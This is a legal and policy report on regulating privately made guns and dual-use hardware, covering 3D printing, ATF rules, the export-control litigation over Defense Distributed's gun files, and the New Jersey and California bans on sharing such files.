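# Governing weapons and dual-use hardware made by one person with AI help

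## What one person needs to make a weapon, and where the law can intervene

A privately made weapon is one made outside a licensed factory, usually at home and often by one person. Guns are the best-known example. A small workshop that can make guns can also make parts for drones and other dual-use hardware, meaning physical goods with civilian uses that can also serve as weapons or help make them. Governments began writing rules for this kind of production in the early 2010s, when 3D printers became cheap. They now also have to consider AI systems that can draw parts, answer technical questions and place orders.

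Making guns at home is an old hobby in the United States. It was legal before the Gun Control Act of 1968, the country's main federal gun law, and remained legal afterwards. In the 1980s and 1990s, a home maker needed metalworking skill, equipment that few hobbyists owned, and some idea of where to find parts without the internet, according to *Privately Made Firearms*, part of a 2022 report by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws. Few people made their own guns, and those guns were often worse than factory ones. ATF attributes the change since then to the internet, where makers could find instructions and buy nearly everything they needed, to plastics strong enough to replace metal in many parts, and to the falling prices of design software and machines.

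Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing estimates that the number of 3D printers in the world has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million (ABC News, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, 2026). The cheaper ones cost several hundred dollars. People use 3D printers to make toys, prosthetic limbs and aeroplane parts, so any rule for printers would affect many people who will never make a gun.

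A control point is a step in manufacture or sale at which a law, company or official can stop, check or record the product. A gun factory has many because it holds a licence, keeps stock records, admits inspectors and sells to dealers who keep their own records. Someone working alone at home has fewer, and finding them requires going through the work in order.

### From a drawing to an object

The work starts with a design file, a digital description of an object. The file can be either an editable shape or a list of instructions for a particular machine. The maker draws the shape in computer-aided design software and can stretch it, cut it or join it to other shapes. A second program then turns the shape into instructions. For a 3D printer, this program divides the shape into thin horizontal layers and works out a path across each one. The printer follows those paths, most often with a nozzle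 that lays down melted plastic, stacking the layers until the object is complete.

Someone inspecting a job can often recognise the editable shape by opening it. The instruction list contains only movements and settings, so an inspector would have to rebuild the shape from them before judging what it was.

Home gunmakers rarely draw their own designs. ATF found that they typically download a file or get one from the company that sold them the machine, and that they share files with each other. The best-known early example is the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol whose files went online in 2013.

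A computer-controlled mill uses a spinning cutter to carve an object out of a solid piece of material, often metal, whereas a printer builds the object up. Factories have used such mills since the 1950s. Small ones appeared in the 1990s, and the first tabletop mill designed specifically for making guns at home went on sale in 2014. A mill costs more than a basic printer but produces metal parts, and with ready-made software its owner needs little or no formal training.

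Manufacturers use plastic for the gun parts that firing stresses least. The first home-printed frames and receivers (roughly, the body of the gun) often failed after a few shots, though ATF judged in 2022 that they had become more reliable. Most people who print guns still print only some of the parts and buy the rest as ordinary metal components. Federal law places few controls on those purchases. ATF's *Does the GCA control the sale of firearms parts?* states that the Gun Control Act does not control parts sales, except for frames, receivers and certain parts of silencers and machine guns.

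Then somebody has to assemble the parts, find any faults and test the result. How much skill this takes depends on how finished the parts are when they arrive. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a case about kits of gun parts, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that some kits require real expertise, uncommon equipment and a lot of time, while a buyer can finish others in perhaps half an hour with common tools. ATF ran five Google searches on phrases related to home-made guns and counted more than 130,000 videos. This count is weak evidence of how many people make guns, because the same video can turn up under several phrases, many of the videos are marketing, and watching one is far from finishing a gun. But it is hard to imagine any law withdrawing the instructions from circulation when so many videos are online.

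A person who wants to sell weapons must also find customers, take payment, and hand over or post the goods. Each step involves a stranger who may tell others or a company that keeps records. Someone who makes one gun to keep at home takes none of these steps.

### Who sees a drone bracket

Suppose a hobby drone pilot wants a bracket that holds a camera at a certain angle, and no shop sells one. The project is harmless and goes through every stage.

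| Stage | What the hobbyist does | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Draws a bracket, or downloads one and alters it | The software company or file-sharing site, if the work happens online; nobody, if it happens offline |
| Material | Buys a spool of plastic | The shop and the card company |
| Printing | Prints the bracket at home | The printer's manufacturer, if the job goes through its online service; otherwise nobody |
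| Bought parts | Orders screws and a camera | Each seller, the card company and the courier |
| Fitting and testing | Bolts it on and flies the drone | The neighbours, perhaps |
| Selling | Offers copies to other hobbyists | The online marketplace, the payment company, the courier and every customer |

Nobody listed in the right-hand column sees the whole project. The shop that sells the plastic learns very little, because the same spool could be used to print a vase. The marketplace learns the most, because the hobbyist has to describe the bracket to sell it. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as design software, a browser or a payment account) could change this, because the company that runs it might see the drawing, the orders and the sales together.

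Seeing the bracket would not reveal much about its purpose either, because a bracket of the same shape could carry a camera or something more dangerous. A gun frame is easier to judge because it has one main use, although a film prop or a toy can look much like one.

### Why US law attaches to one part

A gun is assembled from parts, so a law that controls guns has to specify which parts it covers. The Federal Firearms Act of 1938 covered "any part or parts" of a gun. In 1968 Congress replaced that phrase with "frame or receiver," the part that houses the firing mechanism and usually holds the barrel. According to ATF's *Definition of “Frame or Receiver” and Identification of Firearms* (2021), Senator Dodd had explained in 1965 that treating every small part as a weapon had proved impractical. A federal court in Utah compared the frame or receiver to the chassis of a car, a comparison that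 the gun-rights lawyer Stephen Halbrook quotes with approval in *Comments of Stephen P. Halbrook on ATF 2021R-05* (2021).

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a bare frame or receiver is itself a "firearm", so all federal requirements for selling a gun apply to it. A business that makes or sells one needs a licence, must keep records and must run a background check on a private buyer. The manufacturer must also mark the part with a serial number. When police recover a gun, ATF can start from that number and follow the licensed businesses' records towards a buyer. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) describes tracing this way, and adds that some critics think tracing's dependence on serial numbers is overstated.

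Congress attached the paperwork to one durable part that every gun has, the frame or receiver, which made sense when those parts came from factories. The Supreme Court has noted that in 1968, equipment, materials and designs cost too much for most individuals to make guns reliably. But ATF now lists pistol frames and rifle receivers among the parts for which plastic works well. The part that carries the serial number is therefore one of the parts best suited to home printing, and a person who prints it can buy most of the other parts without a background check.

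ATF's *Firearms Questions and Answers* states that under federal law "an individual may generally make a firearm for personal use," and the law does not limit the technology used. The maker must be legally allowed to possess a gun, which rules out most people with felony convictions. The gun must show up on metal detectors and airport X-ray machines. Silencers, short-barrelled rifles and some other weapons need ATF's approval and registration before they are made, and federal law has barred private individuals from making new machine guns since 1986. That ban also covers a conversion device, a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, because US law treats the device itself as a machine gun.

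Within those limits, the maker need not register the gun or give it a serial number, according to ATF's web page *Privately Made Firearms* (distinct from the 2022 report of the same title). A privately made gun without a serial number is usually called a ghost gun, and it may be legal. A licensed dealer who takes one in must mark it with a serial number within seven days, or before passing it on if that is sooner. About a third of the states go further than federal law and ban or regulate home-made guns without serial numbers.

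Federal law requires a gun manufacturer to have a licence only if he or she is "engaged in the business", which the statute defines as devoting time, attention and labour to making guns as a regular trade, mainly to earn a livelihood and profit from selling them. The definition sets no minimum number of guns. A prosecutor has to show that the person made guns regularly and for that purpose, which is easier with a list of customers than with a single pistol that changed hands. The prosecutor need not prove profit if someone regularly buys and disposes of guns for crime or terrorism.

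How complete a frame must be before these duties apply is still disputed. In 2022 ATF extended them to kits and part-finished frames that a buyer can readily complete. The Supreme Court upheld that rule in March 2025 as consistent with the 1968 Act. However, Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas found in August 2026 that the rule violated the Constitution.

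Prosecution is simpler in countries that license possession, because an unlicensed person with a working gun has already broken the law. Police do not have to show that the maker meant to sell it, or that the frame had reached some stage of completion when it left a shop. In Britain a person needs official permission to have almost any gun, and the Firearms Act 1968 separately forbids making guns or gun parts without government approval. German law bans unlicensed manufacture by any method, and Canada requires a business licence to produce a firearm, whatever machine is used. Police in these countries still have to find the gun, and they are no better able than American police to see what someone is making at home.

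### Four questions for any control point

Rules for files, kits, sellers, machines and printers apply at different stages of making a weapon. It helps to compare them by how many makers they reach, how easily makers can avoid them, how much they burden lawful users, and whether they leave a record.

Serial number requirements apply to every licensed manufacturer but not to people who make guns for personal use. A rule that covers only makers who sell their guns may affect a larger share of guns than of makers, because one unlicensed seller may supply dozens of buyers.

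Avoidance is harder to judge in advance, because makers and their suppliers respond to rules. After ATF proposed in 2021 to regulate part-finished receivers, one manufacturer of tabletop mills began to market a machine that did not need them. Decker expects a similar response to laws requiring printers to refuse gun parts, with criminals changing their designs or taking the job elsewhere. Decker's association supports those laws even though it predicts that they will not work. A rule that people can avoid may still be worth having. If the remaining routes take more skill, money or patience, some would-be makers will give up, most likely the impulsive and the unskilled. The number who give up has to be measured for each rule, because it differs between them.

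Controls impose expense, delay and legal risk on lawful users. Halbrook objected to the 2021 proposal on all three grounds, arguing that people who had ordered unregulated parts by post would have to go through a dealer, pass a background check and pay more, and that conduct which had always been legal would become a felony. The more aggressively printer software looks for gun parts, the more innocent objects it will block. There are 3 million or more printers in the world, while American police forces submitted nearly 27,500 privately made guns to federal authorities in 2023, a figure that includes guns from kits as well as printed ones. Even a low rate of false alarms could therefore affect far more hobbyists than gunmakers.

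The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished between the 1968 Act's background checks, which are meant to keep guns from criminals, and its requirements for licences, sales records and serial numbers, which help the police after a crime. Records can therefore help to find the person responsible even when they stop nobody, while a check that stops many people may leave investigators with no information about those who got through. The government told the Court that its attempts to trace the owners of ghost guns had been "almost entirely futile". New records, such as logs of print jobs or parts orders, could replace some of the missing information, but the vast majority of entries would be for harmless items such as camera brackets and toys, and somebody would have to keep, search and protect the logs.

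## Gun files under US export control, 2012 to 2021

US regulators first tried to control home gunmaking by applying an arms export law to design files. Their opponent was Defense Distributed, a small organisation that Cody Wilson and Benjamin Denio founded in Austin to design guns that anyone could print, and to give away the files. Wilson, a law student at the University of Texas, began raising money for such a gun in 2012. The group later sold a tabletop mill and released an AI tool called GatGPT, but its dispute with the government began with the files.

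Private companies acted before any official did. Stratasys, a 3D printer manufacturer, had leased Wilson a machine. In September 2012, before he had set it up, the company wrote that he might use it for illegal purposes, cancelled the lease and sent a team to collect it. Wilson then visited an ATF office in Austin to ask what the law allowed, and agents questioned him. Federal law generally lets people make guns for their own use, but Stratasys could stop the work because it still owned the printer. Manufacturers rarely own the printers people keep at home.

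MakerBot, another printer manufacturer, ran Thingiverse, a popular site where hobbyists share printable designs. In December 2012 MakerBot removed the site's gun files. Defense Distributed responded by launching DEFCAD, a site specialising in gun files, where it hosted the removed files alongside its own. Submissions from other people grew quickly, and in March 2013 Wilson announced that DEFCAD would become a separate venture with its own search engine for 3D designs.

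On 6 May 2013 Defense Distributed released the files for the Liberator, its single-shot plastic pistol. It named the gun after a cheap pistol that the US planned to drop to resistance fighters in occupied Europe during the Second World War, and the release was at least as much a political gesture as an offer of a useful weapon. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, which licenses arms exports, then told Defense Distributed to take them down, and it did. Copies soon appeared on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site that publicly refused to remove them.

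### Why posting a file counted as exporting it

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 let the President designate "defense articles" and regulate their import and export. Presidents delegated the job to the State Department, which keeps a list of these articles, the Munitions List, and requires a licence to export anything on it. In 2013 the list included ordinary pistols and rifles, as well as "technical data" about them, a category meant for things like blueprints.

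The State Department reasoned that a file for printing a pistol was technical data about a listed weapon. Giving foreigners technical data was an export, and foreigners could download the file from a public website, so anyone who wanted to post it needed the department's approval first. The government had held this position since about 2013, according to *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. Officials did not have to show that any particular foreigner had downloaded the file. Under the department's rules, publishing the data "in a manner that allows access by foreign persons" was enough, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020).

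Customs officers can distinguish rifles sold abroad from rifles sold at home, but a file posted on an open web page is available to Americans and foreigners alike. A law about foreign trade therefore required Americans to get permission before publishing gun files online, even for other Americans. US courts are usually suspicious of such requirements. Commentators compared the dispute to *Bernstein v. United States*, a 1990s challenge to export controls on encryption software, in which judges had treated source code as protected speech.

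In May 2015, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department in federal court in Texas. They argued that the approval requirement violated their rights to free speech, to bear arms and to due process. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have let them post the files while the case continued.

The government replied that some of the files could produce lethal guns that metal detectors would miss. It warned of assassinations, of attacks on aircraft, and of embargoed countries or armed groups printing spare parts. The concern about detection had some basis, since reporters from an Israeli television channel had carried a Liberator into the country's parliament in June 2013, although without its barrel or ammunition. The government also told the court that milder measures would not stop people from evading export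 controls on a large scale.

The trial judge refused the injunction in August 2015, and the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal in September 2016. The appeals court stressed the public interest in national security and the permanent harm that unregulated export could cause. Defense Distributed could still publish later if it won, but no court could recall the files if it published now and lost. This reasoning was weaker for the Liberator files, which strangers had been copying for three years, than for designs that Defense Distributed had not yet released. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018. These decisions concerned only what should happen while the suit went on, so none of them settled whether the Constitution allowed the approval requirement.

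### The settlement and the states' lawsuits

In April 2018 the government asked the trial court to dismiss the suit, arguing that printed weapons posed "unique threats to world peace", according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019). Later that month it agreed to settle. The State Department promised to take certain gun files off the Munitions List through a new rule, to allow their distribution in the meantime through a temporary change to the list, and to send Defense Distributed a letter approving publication. The government also paid the plaintiffs almost $40,000.

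Heather Nauert, the State Department's spokesperson, later said that the government had expected to lose, or probably lose, on free-speech grounds, and that the Justice Department had suggested settling. The government had won at every stage, but those rulings had only kept the files offline for the time being. A final judgment would have had to address the constitutional claims directly.

The timing of the settlement's disclosure made the states suspicious. It became public on 10 July, the day after public comments closed on the new rule that the State Department had proposed on 24 May. The proposed rule covered a wide range of guns and ammunition, and its effect on printed-gun files was easy to miss. One court found that about 12 per cent of the comments to the State Department recognised that effect and opposed it. The appeals court that later reviewed the matter thought the share might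 have been as high as 33 per cent.

On 27 July the State Department made the temporary change and sent its letter, and Defense Distributed posted its files. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Seattle, and on 31 July Judge Robert Lasnik issued an emergency order against the State Department. The court rejected the government's argument that a change in export rules could not injure a state inside the US, calling it "so myopic and restrictive as to be unreasonable". In November 2019 Lasnik ruled that the State Department had acted arbitrarily and had not followed the required procedure.

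By then the government was close to finishing the permanent rule. On 23 January 2020 the State Department published a rule removing non-automatic and semi-automatic guns up to .50 calibre, and the technical data about them, from the Munitions List. The Commerce Department published a companion rule bringing them under its own export controls. State reasoned that shops sell such guns widely and that they give the United States no critical military advantage.

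The move created a problem for gun files that it did not create for guns. The State Department's rules treat publishing technical data as a kind of export, but the Commerce Department generally exempts published information from export control. Commerce counts as published any material in open libraries, papers given at public conferences, and anything on a website that everyone can visit. If Commerce had applied this exemption to gun files, anyone could have freed a file from control by posting it.

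Commerce's original proposal, in May 2018, would have exempted gun files posted online from export control, as critics pointed out. The final rule added a paragraph, 15 CFR 734.7(c), that removes some gun files from this exemption. The department conceded that printed guns had no significant military use, but it judged that better printers and materials made commercially viable printed guns "inevitable" and that unrestricted posting could help traffickers and terrorists abroad.

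Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued the same day, arguing that the new control was ineffective. *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, a report by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, quotes their claim that the transfer "would effectively deregulate" the files. On 6 March 2020, three days before the rules were due to take effect, Judge Richard Jones blocked the part of the State Department's rule that covered files for printing guns. Responsibility for the guns themselves moved to Commerce on schedule. One of Jones's main objections was that the new paragraph, which tightened Commerce's original proposal, had appeared only in the final version, so nobody had been able to comment on it.

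The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed Jones by two votes to one in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). In 1989 Congress had barred courts from reviewing the "designation" of items as defense articles, and the case depended on whether that word included removals. The states argued that it covered only decisions to add items to the Munitions List, so courts could review decisions to remove them. The majority replied that the 1976 Act had given the President only a power to "designate", which administrations had always used both to add and to remove items, and that the word had the same scope in 1989. Judge Robert Whaley, dissenting, pointed out that in 1981 Congress had separately required 30 days' notice to its committees for removals, and inferred that it regarded them as a different kind of decision.

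The majority found Commerce's half of the transfer even easier to uphold, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. The court did not address free speech. Its reasoning also makes the control on gun files easy to undo, because states could not bring the ordinary procedural claims if a later administration deleted paragraph (c), however poor its reasons. Commerce took control of the files on 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

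### What the Commerce rule covers

Paragraph (c) applies to software or technology for producing a complete firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver. The file must be in an electronic format, "such as AMF or G-code", and "ready for insertion" into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or any other equipment that can use it to make the item. An AMF file describes a shape to a printer, and G-code lists machine movements. Someone must also have posted the file on the internet. If all of these conditions hold, the exemption for published information does not apply and the poster needs a licence.

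Two days after it took over, the department published its reading of these words in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021). In the most important answer, the Bureau treats an editable file as covered if software can convert it into machine instructions with "no or minimal" extra work by the user. Since the program that slices a shape into layers does most of that work automatically, this reading probably covers most finished designs for printable frames. It leaves out rough drawings and unfinished models. The answer is guidance, not law, and is broader than the explanation the Bureau published with the rule in 2020, which stressed files ready for direct insertion into a machine. A publisher could ask a court to prefer the narrower 2020 explanation.

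People can apply for a licence, but the Bureau's policy is to refuse. It reasons that posting a file publicly exports it to every embargoed country and sanctioned person. Posting without a licence can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. The Bureau also treats attempts to get round the rule as violations.

The table shows how the rule applies to some common cases.

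| What someone in the US does | Does it need a licence? |
| --- | --- |
| Posts a ready-to-print file for a pistol frame on an open website | Yes, and the Bureau's policy is to refuse |
| Posts an editable shape of the same frame that software can easily convert | Yes, on the Bureau's reading |
| Posts a file for a rifle's stock on an open website | No, because the exemption for published information applies |
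| Posts a file for a conversion device | Yes, but from the State Department, because these devices remain on the Munitions List |
| Publishes a printed book about gunmaking | No |
| Emails a frame file to a foreign national living in the US | Generally yes, except for Canadians |
| Gives a frame file to another American inside the country | No |

Paragraph (c) is limited to files for frames, receivers and complete guns, following the Gun Control Act's definition of a firearm. Its list of weapon categories leaves out ordinary shotguns, so files for shotgun receivers appear to fall outside it. The State Department still controls files for silencers and fully automatic guns, and its broader theory of publication still applies to them. Commerce also licenses exports of some manufacturing equipment under separate rules.

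The largest omission is sharing inside the United States. Export law concerns foreigners, so the Bureau has no authority over an American who gives a file to another American, or over anyone who prints a gun at home. A website can offer covered files to visitors in the United States and Canada without a licence under paragraph (c), but its operator must positively know that every downloader is in one of those countries and that none is a national of a third country or on a US government blacklist. The operator has to do more to check this than ask visitors to tick a box. An open site need not know who its visitors are, but a site that met these conditions would hold a list of who downloaded each file. The rule may therefore produce some records of gun-file downloads by people it was never meant to stop.

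The Bureau defended this narrow scope as a way of respecting free speech. It argued that a ready-to-print file is "functional" because it can make a machine produce a gun, and that limits on such files do not violate the First Amendment. People may still describe, discuss and criticise gun designs, and libraries may keep their books. Before the Bureau drew this distinction, a few commenters on the 2018 proposal had argued that controlling information about gunmaking was impractical because it was already widely available in books, videos and forums. They were largely right about availability, but a finished file lets a machine do much of the work that a book leaves to the reader. How much this difference matters legally depends on whether a file is more like an instruction manual or a machine part, a question courts later faced in litigation over New Jersey's ban on sharing gun files.

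The control has also lasted through several changes of policy. In April 2024 Commerce tightened controls on gun exports, created new categories for some weapons, and added three of those categories to paragraph (c). In September 2025 it withdrew nearly all of the 2024 restrictions, which manufacturers said would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales. But it kept the new categories and did not amend the part of the regulations that contains paragraph (c), according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025). The paragraph was still in force on 13 August 2026, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

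### Why the files stayed online

Defense Distributed put its library back online after the Ninth Circuit's decision. The Bureau said that no decision, including that one, had authorised anyone to post covered files and that, to its knowledge, the State Department had never done so either. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the State Department's letter of July 2018, unless the Bureau considered the letter void after Judge Lasnik's ruling. Whether a particular posting broke the law after May 2021 depended on the file and on who could download it.

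Whether one website could legally post the files had little effect on whether people could find them. By the time the State Department sent its letter in 2013, the file had been downloaded more than 100,000 times, and anyone who had it could post it on another site, so taking down the original page did not remove the copies. The states faced the same problem after the four days in July 2018. Their emergency order could stop Defense Distributed from posting further, but it could not retrieve what people had already saved.

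Foreign and anonymous hosts made enforcement harder. The Pirate Bay boasted that in almost ten years it had never removed a listing because of outside pressure. The Bureau holds that a covered file remains under control however many times people have downloaded it, and that everyone who reposts it needs a separate licence. Prosecutors may therefore be able to charge each new poster, but they still have to identify the person and bring him or her before an American court. Foreign servers were only part of the problem, because copies also stayed up on GitHub, a large American site where programmers share code.

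From 2013 until July 2018, Defense Distributed kept the files off its site while it litigated, as the government wanted, but people who were not parties to the case spread them anyway. The slowness of the courts is therefore a less convincing explanation for the failure than it first appears. The delay did more damage to the law itself, because eight years after the first letter the courts had not finally decided whether the government may require a licence to post a gun file. Nauert's account suggests that this uncertainty pushed the State Department to settle. Control of the rules changed hands several times, but the rules did not become much clearer for large companies deciding what to host.

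Export control may still have helped by influencing what these companies published. Defense Distributed was about as determined a publisher as the government could have faced, yet it took down its best-known files within days of receiving a letter. A business with more to lose and no interest in guns would probably give up sooner. If well-known sites refuse gun files, someone with a passing interest has to look elsewhere and may be unable to tell a tested design from a bad or altered copy. These obstacles may deter some people.

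But the evidence for this is thin. Stratasys and MakerBot both acted in 2012, before the State Department made any demand, so export control cannot explain their decisions. Copies of the files later turned up on Thingiverse, which suggests that even a willing company struggled to keep them out. Nobody seems to have measured how many people looked for a gun file, failed to find one on a familiar site and gave up. Export control probably made some American companies more cautious about hosting gun files, but there is little sign that it made the Liberator hard to get.

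Turning a downloaded file into a working gun was also difficult, especially in 2013. A Liberator made for a Finnish television programme under a licensed gunsmith's supervision shattered during its test. The 100,000 downloads are therefore weak evidence of how many people made a pistol, and some of the downloaders must have been journalists or just curious. The State Department had chosen to control the files, which were the easiest thing to copy, while printing was still unreliable. Good files became more useful as printers improved, but by then many more people had copies.

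As feared, US export control did not stop the files from reaching people abroad. In 2014 a man in Japan, where gun laws are among the strictest in the world, printed five Liberators. After he posted videos of them online, police arrested him that May under Japan's own laws and found that at least two of the guns could kill. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

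## Laws against sharing gun files, 2018 to 2026

The export rules left Americans free to give gun files to one another, and some states have tried to stop them. New Jersey began in July 2018, just as the State Department's settlement put Defense Distributed's library back online. Its attorney general wrote to demand that the organisation stop publishing gun files "for use by New Jersey residents". New Jersey had no law about such files yet, so the letter relied on the general law of negligence and public nuisance. Defense Distributed took the files off its site by 31 July, then sent them by post on USB drives and memory cards from August to November.

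In November 2018 New Jersey's legislature created two crimes. One is using a 3D printer or similar device to make a gun, receiver, magazine or gun component without being registered or licensed as a manufacturer. The other is distributing, to anyone in the state who has no such licence, digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make any of those things. Both are second-degree crimes, which normally carry five to ten years in prison.

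The law defines "distribute" broadly. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reprints the full text, which includes giving, lending, displaying and advertising a file, whether or not for money, and agreeing to distribute one. Handing someone a file on a USB drive counts, as does posting it on a website. The law also covers magazines and components, which the Commerce Department's rule on posted files leaves out. But it does not punish the person who receives a file, and it applies only to instructions in the form of a digital model, so a printed book about gunmaking remains legal.

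Defense Distributed has obeyed this law while challenging it in court. Since 2020 it has offered files online only to visitors who pass a screening, and it turns away people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. The law has therefore worked as the legislature wanted for one well-known publisher, but a New Jersey resident can still look for the same files among copies that other people made before and after 2018.

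The lawsuit took more than seven years to reach an appeals ruling on free speech, largely because the courts disagreed about which of them should hear it. In 2021 a federal judge in Texas sent the claims against New Jersey to a court in that state. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, ruled in 2022 that the transfer was wrong. By then it could only tell the Texas judge to ask the New Jersey court to return the case, which that court refused to do. The New Jersey court dismissed the suit in September 2023, and the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026.

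### When code counts as speech

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026), writing for the Third Circuit, distinguished coverage, which is whether the First Amendment applies to an activity at all, from protection, which is whether it then defeats a particular law. A government can still win on protection if it has a good enough reason for the law and has not restricted too much. The ruling is only about coverage.

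Code is an awkward case because the same text can inform a person and operate a machine. Three appeals courts had considered it about 25 years earlier, and Defense Distributed relied on their decisions. In *Bernstein*, a case about encryption, the Ninth Circuit held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was expressive for cryptographers because they used it to state and test ideas. The court later withdrew that opinion, so it is not binding. In another challenge to encryption controls, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers can exchange ideas through it.

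In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit's reasoning depended more on who was communicating with whom. The court treated code as speech in the constitutional sense when one programmer showed it to another, but not when a programmer used it to give commands to a computer. It still upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the software could make a computer do.

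Krause accepted from these cases that code can be speech but rejected the idea that it always is. Unlike a musical score, code can have a purely functional use, making a machine do something that expresses nothing. Nor is an act protected just because it could teach somebody something. In an example Krause took from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, robbing a bank can show a person how it is done, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob one. Likewise, a law against distributing ransomware is not unconstitutional just because ransomware is made of code.

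Under the resulting rule, the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, meaning code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone who invokes the Amendment must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it in practice, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

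Defense Distributed lost because its complaint lacked necessary facts. It listed file formats and referred to "files concerning" the Liberator and other guns, but did not explain which of them could program a printer. A text file about federal gun law cannot program a printer, so New Jersey's law does not restrict it, and a file "concerning" the Liberator might be a history of the pistol. The complaint also described every file as an important expression of technical, scientific, artistic and political matter. The court treated that as a bare conclusion, because the complaint contained too few facts about how anyone used the files to express anything. The trial judge had explained what was missing and offered a chance to add it, but Defense Distributed chose to appeal without changing the complaint.

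Two other claims failed. Defense Distributed argued that "may be used" was too vague, because one programmer might be able to use a file that another could not. The court replied that the law depends on what the file can do, which a jury can decide from evidence, not on a particular programmer's skill. The plaintiffs' claim under the right to bear arms failed because none had alleged that the law stopped them from printing a gun.

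The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether a file for a printable frame is speech. It conceded that design files may not fit neatly into the usual distinction between source code and object code, the version that computers read. Under its test, a list of printer movements seems least likely to count as speech, because hardly anyone reads one for its ideas. An editable model is harder to classify. People open such models to study and alter them, but slicing software can also turn a finished one into machine instructions with little human effort. A written guide to assembling the gun has the strongest claim because it is ordinary prose, although it may be just as useful to someone making a gun. Even if a future plaintiff proves that a model is expressive, New Jersey could still defend its ban, as the government did successfully in *Corley*.

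### The petition to the Supreme Court

On 10 August 2026, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation petitioned the Supreme Court to take the case. They accept that a court may consider what a file can make a machine do, but argue that the Third Circuit did so too early and that this should matter only when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction. They compare the files to threats and incitement, which can cause real harm but which courts treat as speech before asking when the government may punish them.

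Because the coverage question comes first, a plaintiff who fails on it loses before New Jersey has to produce any evidence that its ban prevents crime. The petitioners also complain that people with unfamiliar technology would have to supply something close to expert testimony to start a case. That is a fair worry for a small publisher with a new kind of file, but less so for Defense Distributed, which knows its files well and turned down the chance to describe them.

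The petitioners claim that the Third Circuit has created a disagreement with the Sixth, and the Supreme Court often takes cases to settle disagreements between appeals courts. They say their complaint would have been enough under *Junger*. They also say that the Second Circuit largely agrees with *Junger*, and that in 2022 the D.C. Circuit described the appeals courts as unanimous that writing and sharing code is speech. But the D.C. Circuit did not have to resolve that point, because the government had conceded it.

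Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison with musical scores by name, so the disagreement is real, but it may not have decided this case. *Junger* concerned source code that a professor had written to show how computers work, and did not involve three-dimensional shapes. A court that followed it would still have needed to know which of Defense Distributed's files New Jersey had banned. The Second Circuit's position is also closer to the Third's than it appears in the petition, because the Second Circuit also held that commands to a computer are not speech.

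The petitioners' first question, however, was whether the New Jersey court had to return the case to Texas. If the justices decided only that question, and in the petitioners' favour, the dispute over gun files could start again in the Texas courts.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond to the petition in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), but the U.S. Supreme Court asked for a response on 24 September. The request suggests that at least one justice wanted to look more closely, though the Court rejects many petitions after requesting a response. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the docket listed no decision on whether the Court would hear the case.

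### California's suit against Gatalog and CTRLPEW

Since 2023, California has prohibited the distribution of "digital firearm manufacturing code" to people in the state, with exceptions for federally licensed gun manufacturers, soldiers on duty, police and forensic laboratories. It relies on civil suits to enforce the ban, whereas New Jersey's law allows prison sentences. A California court can order a publisher to stop and impose penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation. Because the suits are civil, the state does not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

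Two additions took effect on 1 January 2026. One allows suits against anyone who knowingly, wilfully or recklessly causes, promotes or facilitates the unlawful manufacture of guns. The other creates a rebuttable presumption based on owning or managing the website or platform involved, according to CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). These provisions may help officials when several people and companies share the work of designing, approving and hosting files.

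Five weeks later the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the Gatalog Foundation, CTRLPEW and three men connected with them in state court in San Francisco. Bonta and Chiu relied on both file provisions and on California's unfair competition law. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney Chiu and Attorney General Bonta sue websites* (2026) describes Gatalog as a group of websites and people that distributes the code unlawfully. Matthew Larosiere, one of the defendants, replied that Gatalog is just a collection of hobbyists who found each other, according to the American Rifleman's *California is Going After Out-Of-State Home Gunsmiths* (2026).

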